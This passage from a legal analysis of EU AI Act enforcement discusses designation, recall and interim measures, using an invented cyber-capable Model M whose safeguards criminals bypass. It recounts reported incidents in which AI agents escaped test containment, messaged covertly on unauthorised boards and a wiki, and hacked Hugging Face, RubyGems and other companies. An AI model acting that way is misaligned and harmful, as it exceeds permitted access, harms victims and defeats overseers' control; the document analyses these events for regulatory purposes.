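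To justify a ban, the Commission needs a scientific basis for concluding that a risk exists, and must explain why a milder measure would not be enough. Designating a model under Annex XIII instead requires good evidence that its capabilities or impact match those of models already classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission does not need to estimate first how many attacks the model will cause, because assessing such risks is one of the duties that designation imposes on the provider.

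The evidence of equivalence must still pass the *Tetra Laval* test. The Commission also has discretion, since under Article 52(4) it "may" designate a model. After the fipronil judgment, it should write at least a short note on the likely cost to the provider and the consequences of not designating the model. The cost could be considerable for a small company or a university that has released an open-source model.

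### Reassessment and the public list

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation under Article 52(4) six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, so a provider that missed the two-month deadline for going to court cannot use it to contest the original decision. The Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

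A provider may have replaced its model by the time it can request reassessment, six months after designation. The most plausible new reason for a request is that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission could respond that the model is as dangerous as before, but it would then have to explain why the model still belongs in a category that the Act defines partly by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 52(5) does not give the same right to request reassessment to providers whose models were classified through the compute presumption. If one of them produced convincing new evidence, the Commission would still be unwise to ignore it, since *Pfizer* required the institutions to take new research into account when they reviewed a measure.

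The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list must include every model with that status, so a listing does not in itself show that the Commission designated the model. Press reports about designations should also be read carefully because several EU laws use the word. In August 2026, for example, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). That designation depends on how many people visit a service and did not classify the models behind it under the AI Act.

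### An invented example: Model M

Suppose a company releases Model M, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained with 6 × 10^24 operations. It is average at most tasks but unusually good at cyberattacks. In tests on 50 simulated company networks, it takes control of 30. Three other models, each trained with slightly more than 10^25 operations, take control of 22, 28 and 33. The best model available takes control of 45. Model M has 3,000 business users in the EU.

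The AI Office should first check the company's reported compute of 6 × 10^24 operations. If the company left out 5 × 10^24 operations used to generate synthetic training data, the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies and the company has to rebut it. If the reported figure is correct, the burden stays with the Commission, which must use the criteria in Annex XIII.

The file should contain the results for all four models under the same conditions, including tools and time limits, and show how uncertain those results are. With 50 networks, a result of 60 per cent is compatible with a true success rate of about 46 to 74 per cent. Model M is therefore hard to distinguish from the three models just above the threshold, but is clearly weaker than the best one. The case for designation depends on comparing Model M with models near the threshold, so the Commission must defend that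 choice of comparison.

The file should also cover the other criteria, including those that favour the company. Model M has fewer than 10,000 business users, so the Commission cannot presume a wide reach and has to rely on the model's capabilities. The Commission should also find out whether the test networks resembled exercises in the model's training data, because that could have inflated the score. The file should name the people who designed and ran the tests and record their experience in cybersecurity.

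The company must have an opportunity to respond before the Commission decides. It needs the preliminary findings and enough detail about the tests to repeat them or find a flaw. ByteDance had a week to reply to a letter about its own notification, but a company that has never seen the Office's tests should have longer. The Commission should also put every important fact to the company. In *ByteDance*, the Commission had not told the company that it believed TikTok belonged to a wider ecosystem of services. The Commission still won because its other reasons were sufficient, but the case for designating Model M depends almost entirely on the cyber tests.

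The Act does not require the Commission to consult the scientific panel before designating Model M on its own initiative. The Commission would still be wise to ask for the panel's opinion, because the decision depends on a technical comparison. Customers and competitors have no right to a hearing.

The company's best argument, which it is likely to make, is that Model M is mediocre in every other field and so cannot be equivalent to an advanced general-purpose model. The Commission can answer that the Act also covers serious harm from a single kind of ability, and that someone can break into a hospital's computers without being good at chemistry. But it has to make that argument in the decision, and writing that the model "shows strong cyber capabilities" would not be enough. The Commission should identify the version tested, compare it with the other models, go through the seven criteria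 and explain why the weak results elsewhere do not outweigh the strong ones.

Suppose that, a month before the decision, the company releases an updated version that takes control of only 12 networks. The Commission cannot designate the model based on the old results alone, just as it could not rely on old data about Marketplace. It may still have good grounds for designation if the earlier version remains available, or if a user can restore the lost ability with a little extra training. The Office would have to test the new version to find out.

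## Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

A designated model can stay on the market. To restrict a model's availability in the EU or take it off the market, the Commission has to use Article 93 of the AI Act, which sets a strict condition for requesting better safeguards but almost none for a recall.

### What Article 93 allows

The European Commission's *Article 93* reproduces the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

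- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot. Withdrawing a system stops its further supply. Recalling it also requires the provider to take it back from customers who already have it, or to disable it. The difference is small for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, since the provider can cut off every customer at once. It matters more when anyone can download the weights, because the provider can stop offering them but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded, so a recall may achieve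 little.

A "request" under Article 93 is close to an order, because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7 per cent figure in some news reports is for prohibited uses of AI. Since a request exposes the provider to a fine, the provider should be able to challenge it under Article 263 TFEU without first refusing to comply.

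Article 93 does not mention requests to comply with Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a provider for neglecting those duties, but it must evaluate the model before it can request a particular safeguard.

### Whether a recall needs stronger grounds

Read literally, Article 93 makes a recall, the most serious measure, the easiest to justify. It requires an evaluation and a serious concern before the Commission requests mitigation, but neither before a recall. Courts often treat such differences in wording as deliberate. Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, likewise mentions identified systemic risks only in connection with mitigation. The difference also makes practical sense, because an evaluation takes time and the Commission may need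 to stop a model that is already causing harm.

However, this would have strange consequences. If a model gave slightly too much help to people writing computer viruses, the Commission could have it withdrawn without evaluating it, but would have to evaluate it before requesting a better filter.

The other reading relies on the principle of proportionality, which binds the Commission whatever the Act provides. A measure must be suitable for its purpose and the least burdensome of the suitable measures, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aim. The words "necessary and appropriate" repeat much of this test. The Commission also needs the scientific assessment that *Pfizer* requires, or at least the reliable evidence that *Tetra Laval* requires. It could hardly show that a recall was necessary if it lacked even the serious concern that would justify a milder measure.

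Regulation 2019/1020 governs how national authorities in the EU check products such as toys and machinery. Under Article 19, as published by EUR-Lex (2024), they must have a product withdrawn or recalled if no other effective means would eliminate a serious risk, or else prohibit its sale. They must decide whether the risk is serious by assessing the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur. The existence of a safer rival product is not enough to make the risk serious. The AI Act extends Article 18 of that regulation to providers of general-purpose models, but not Article 19. The Commission must still act proportionately, even if, as it could argue, the legislature left Article 19 out on purpose. Article 19 mostly applies the principle of proportionality to products, and the legislature could not exempt the Commission from that principle by leaving out a cross-reference.

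The reading based on proportionality is therefore more convincing. The difference in wording still means that the Commission does not need a formal Article 92 evaluation before it restricts a model. It can rely on incident reports, tests by other public bodies and the scientific panel's advice, provided that together they amount to an assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow.

Proportionality may also restrain the Commission more here than it restrained the Council in 1998. In both antibiotics cases, the court asked only whether a complete ban was manifestly inappropriate, and upheld it. The Council had few useful alternatives, because an additive works in much the same way on every farm. The Commission can restrict one version of a model, one function or one group of customers, so it will find it harder to explain why only a complete withdrawal would work.

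The Commission could restrict a model's availability until the provider repairs a safeguard. The provider might object that this is really a request for mitigation, which requires an evaluation. The objection is arguable, but few providers would want it to succeed if the alternative were an unconditional restriction.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The dialogue is optional, so a provider cannot have a restriction annulled merely because the Office did not hold a dialogue.

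One advantage of commitments is that Article 93 does not require an evaluation before the Commission accepts them, whereas the Commission needs one before it can request mitigation. A willing provider can therefore improve its safeguards under a binding decision before the Office finishes testing.

A provider risks accepting too much to avoid something worse, and competition law offers little protection against this. In *Alrosa* (2010), De Beers had promised the Commission that it would stop buying rough diamonds from Alrosa, a Russian producer, and Alrosa objected. The Court of Justice held that the Commission only had to check that the commitments met its concerns and that the companies had not offered milder ones that would work equally well. The Commission did not have to limit the commitments to what it could have imposed itself. If the EU courts apply *Alrosa* to AI models, a provider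 should put its milder offers in writing.

The European Commission must still examine whether the commitments will work, since a careless settlement leaves the public exposed to the model's risks. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, it may reopen fine proceedings after a settlement if the provider breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

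### Stronger safeguards against a fine than against a recall

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives a provider detailed rights when the Commission proposes to fine it. The Commission must send the provider preliminary findings setting out its provisional case and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission can disregard late submissions, but it may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires.

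Once it has the preliminary findings, the provider can also ask for access to the file. It receives every document cited in the findings, with confidential passages removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see most of the remaining documents in full, but the provider's employees cannot. This could be awkward in a dispute about test results, because the engineers who know the model best usually work for the provider.

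The regulation applies these rights to preliminary findings in fine proceedings. It does not expressly extend them to a restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93, even though such a measure may cost a company far more than a fine. For example, a company with annual revenue of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If a quarter of that revenue comes from the EU and all of its EU revenue depends on one model, a withdrawal would cost the company about €6.8 million a day in revenue, so the loss would exceed the maximum fine after 44 days.

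A general rule in the regulation may help the company by requiring the Commission to consider the provider's ability to exercise its right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act. The rule is broad enough to cover a deadline for commenting on a proposed recall, but it guarantees no minimum period. New procedural rules in preparation will not fill that gap, because the draft discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, published in November 2026, covers AI systems, not models.

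### What Article 94 and the general duty add

Article 94 of the AI Act applies Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 to providers of general-purpose models, with the necessary changes. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for its measure, communicate the measure without delay, and tell the company how and by when it can challenge it. To challenge a Commission measure, a provider must bring an action before the General Court within two months.

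The authority must also hear the company before taking the measure and give it at least 10 working days (normally two weeks) to respond. The minimum in fine proceedings is three weeks. The authority may skip the prior hearing only if urgency makes it impossible, on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the legislation protects. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

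Recital 164 describes Article 18 as a safeguard "where needed" beyond the Act's own procedural rights. The Commission might use these words to argue that a structured dialogue makes a hearing unnecessary. But Article 94 contains no such limit, and a recital cannot take away a right that an article grants. A dialogue could serve as the hearing only if the provider knew which measure the Commission was considering, had seen the main evidence and had enough time to answer.

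Although Article 18 does not mention access to the file, the Charter gives everyone access to their own file, subject to confidentiality, and does not limit this right to fine proceedings. A provider facing a recall should therefore receive at least the test results and expert advice that the Commission intends to use, as the Munich microscope case also suggests.

The duty of careful examination also applies after the provider replies. If the provider shows that the Office tested an old version of the model, the Commission must check this before it acts. A hearing would be of little use if the Commission had already drafted its decision and meant to adopt it whatever the provider said.

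### Interim measures and the missing infringement

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a further power that Article 93 does not mention. Before it opens fine proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers. The Commission must also find, at first sight, that the provider has infringed the Act. It must identify the obligation and have evidence of a breach, but it does not have to complete its investigation or answer every possible defence.

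A dangerous model may therefore fall outside Article 5(3) if its provider has broken no rule. Suppose a provider tests its model thoroughly, installs good safeguards and reports incidents promptly. An outsider then discovers a way around the safeguards that no competent tester would have expected. The model is dangerous, but the provider has arguably done everything that Article 55 required. The Commission could answer that the duty to mitigate systemic risks continues after release, and that a provider breaches it by leaving a known weakness open. That argument works if the provider delays a repair, but it is much less convincing when the weakness has just been discovered.

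In the opposite case, a provider commits a minor infringement and its model is dangerous for an unrelated reason. Article 5(3) does not expressly require a link between the infringement and the danger. A court should probably require one, since a missing copyright document would be a poor reason to use emergency powers against a risk of cyberattacks.

The requirement of an infringement matters less if the Commission can use Article 93. That article does not require a breach for restriction, withdrawal or recall, and its wording on mitigation clearly refers to a risk. Recital 164 creates some doubt, because it presents all these measures as ways to enforce the provider's obligations. But if every restriction required a breach, the Commission could not restrict a model over a newly discovered danger until the provider had mishandled it, which would defeat much of the purpose of regulating systemic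 risk.

It is also doubtful whether the Commission could lawfully create the power in Article 5(3). The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act as its basis. The first concerns the arrangements for evaluations, and the second concerns the arrangements and procedural safeguards for fine proceedings. An order to keep a model off the market is neither an evaluation nor a safeguard for the provider. The regulation's description of its scope does not mention interim measures.

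The Court of Justice held in *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014) that an implementing act under Article 291 TFEU may specify how to apply legislation but may not add to it or amend it. When the legislature wants the Commission to have interim powers, it usually grants them itself, as it did in the 2003 regulation on competition procedure, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. All three also require interim measures to have a limited duration, but Article 5(3) does not.

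The Commission's best reply is *Camera Care* (1980). The competition regulation of the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them because it could not otherwise effectively use its power to end infringements. The measures had to be urgent, temporary and limited to what the situation required, and the companies kept their right to a hearing. The Commission could argue that Article 5(3) similarly protects its power to restrict models under Article 93.

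No court has ruled on this, and both arguments are inferences from other fields. The objection seems slightly stronger, because the legislature has had decades since *Camera Care* to learn to grant such powers expressly. A provider could raise the objection under Article 277 TFEU when challenging an interim measure, even after the deadline for challenging the regulation itself has passed. The Commission would be safer acting under Article 93 and using the urgency exception in Article 18, since the legislature adopted both.

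### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave the Commission its first serious occasion to consider these powers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The next day, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally.

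Brando Benifei, a former rapporteur for the AI Act in the European Parliament, gave a different account of the OpenAI incident, complaining that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The officials were better placed to know what they had received, but they also had a reason to look well informed. The date the EU learned of the incident matters legally because a court judges a measure on what the institution knew, or should have known, when it acted.

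On 31 July the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as its powers took effect two days later. Even then, a recall based on the companies' first accounts would have been hard to defend. The danger was no longer hypothetical, but the Commission would have needed to know which models were responsible, whether customers could use them, and whether they would behave the same way outside a test.

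More evidence appeared over the next six weeks. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists the September events. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also exchanged messages on a wiki in Graz, Austria. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 11 September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked the software distribution service RubyGems in May.

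That same day, when a journalist asked about the incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers must "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models and demand mitigation, and in extreme cases could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He described the powers correctly and treated a recall as a last resort, which fits the reading based on proportionality better than the literal one. A provider might quote his first remark in a complaint of bias, but a general criticism does not show that the Commission had already decided what to do about a particular model.

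By then, the Commission had good evidence that OpenAI's containment had failed more than once. The attack on RubyGems made it hard to dismiss the July incident as an isolated accident, and the misuse of the Austrian wiki showed an effect inside the EU. This evidence would have supported a request for information, an evaluation and an urgent structured dialogue about containment. It might also have supported a temporary restriction on a released model, if tests had shown that the model escaped under conditions that customers could set up.

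It would not have supported a recall of OpenAI's models in general. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The Commission cannot withdraw or recall a model that nobody outside the company has. To act against a released model, the Commission would have had to explain why that model shared the dangerous behaviour, much as the Council had to compare bacitracin zinc with other antibiotics. ENISA had only just begun to test GPT-6 Astra, and the test results could have provided that comparison.

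The Commission might try to block the future release of the internal model. Andrš argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. But the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. OpenAI is such a provider because of its other models, but not every duty necessarily extends to a model it does not release. In mid-October, when the Commission was investigating both companies, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still treated the Act's coverage of escaped test models as an open question.

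The timing of OpenAI's incident report could matter for interim measures. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Cornelißen cites a news report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it, and Regnier would not say when the incident report arrived. If the incident report was late, the Commission could probably find an infringement at first sight. But a late report does not in itself create an urgent risk of serious damage, so the Commission would still have had to show that the danger was continuing.

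Binding commitments on containment would probably have been the best first response. Both companies were already talking to the Commission, and the main weakness was in how they ran their own tests. A recall would have taken products away from European customers without making those tests any safer.

### An urgent restriction on Model M

Suppose the Commission has designated Model M, the invented model that is unusually good at cyberattacks. Four months later, criminals use it to break into two European hospitals, getting around its safeguards with a trick published online. The AI Office's testers try the trick 20 times and succeed 18 times. The provider reports the problem the same day and expects to fix it within three weeks. Meanwhile, the criminals break into about two more hospitals a week.

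The provider tested its safeguards properly and reacted quickly, so it may not have infringed the Act. The Commission should therefore act under Article 93 rather than Article 5(3). A request for mitigation would not be enough, because the provider is already working on the repair and the attacks will continue until the repair is ready.

The Commission must then decide how much to restrict. The criminals need Model M to work as an agent with access to other computers, while most of its 3,000 business users in the EU use it to draft and summarise documents. The Commission could suspend the agent functions and leave the rest available. Before it does, the testers should check that the trick is much less useful without those functions. If the criminals could carry out the attacks themselves by following instructions written by the model, the narrower restriction would fail, and the Commission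 would have better grounds for suspending the whole model.

If the Commission gave the provider 10 working days to respond, the criminals would break into about four more hospitals in that time. That is a good reason to use the urgency exception, but not to deny the provider any chance to comment. The Commission could send the provider the test results in the morning and ask for comments by the next day. The provider might know that the trick works only on an older version, or that it can disable the dangerous function within hours. The full hearing would take place after the restriction took effect.

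The statement of reasons can be short, but it must be specific. It should identify the version of Model M, describe the attacks and the 18 successful tests, and state what the Office does not yet know, such as how many criminals are using the trick. It should explain why the Commission could not wait 10 working days and why a milder measure would not stop the attacks. It should also cover the effect on customers, including any hospitals that use Model M's agent functions to look for weaknesses in their own networks. The Commission might exempt them if the provider can verify who they are.

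Article 93 sets no maximum duration for a restriction. Thirty days would suit this case, because the provider expects to finish the repair in three weeks and the Office needs time to test it. The restriction should then end unless the Commission renews it with new reasons. The Council gave itself two years to re-examine the antibiotics ban, which would be far too long for a model that may change every month.

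The decision should also state what evidence would end the restriction. If the trick fails in 300 consecutive tests on the repaired model, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it now works less than 1 per cent of the time. They should also test obvious variations of the trick, since criminals will try them. If the repair succeeds, the Commission has to lift the restriction, even if it would like to keep the model off the market for another reason. If the repair fails, the Commission can extend the restriction or consider a withdrawal, but it must examine the new facts first.

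This review matters more to the provider than a court case does. Bringing an action does not suspend a Commission decision, and a court will suspend it only if the case is urgent and the balance of interests favours suspension. Pfizer failed to obtain a suspension and waited more than three years for its judgment. By the time a court ruled on Model M, the provider would probably have stopped selling it.

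### When waiting may be irreversible

Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may object to this procedure and argue that the Commission should restrict a model as soon as a catastrophe seems possible, and assess the evidence afterwards. Their reason would be that restricting a model later can't undo the harm if an agent has already copied itself to computers around the world, or a model has already helped someone release a pathogen.

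Under the urgency rule in *Pfizer*, the assessment has to be only as thorough as the circumstances permit, which removes much of this objection. In the court's own example, mad cow disease, the Commission banned exports of British beef a week after the British advisers' statement, and the Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998. The Commission may also act on a much lower probability of harm when the harm would be irreversible than when it could be put right.

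A week might still be too long for an agent that spreads in hours. The Commission can save time by preparing. Under the implementing regulation, it may keep a standing list of independent experts and appoint members of the scientific panel without a selection procedure. It could also agree emergency contacts with the main providers and have its tests ready. With these preparations, it can obtain useful advice in a day. If the Commission has not prepared, a court may blame it for part of the urgency.

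Under *Pfizer*, however, the Commission may not act on a merely conceivable catastrophe, even when it has very little time. Allowing this would let the Commission ban whichever models it chose, because someone can imagine a catastrophe involving almost any capable model. A mistaken ban can also do lasting damage, for example if hospitals lose the model that finds weaknesses in their networks while criminals keep using a model they have already downloaded. People who think that even a tiny, unsupported possibility of extinction justifies a ban will still find this rule too strict.
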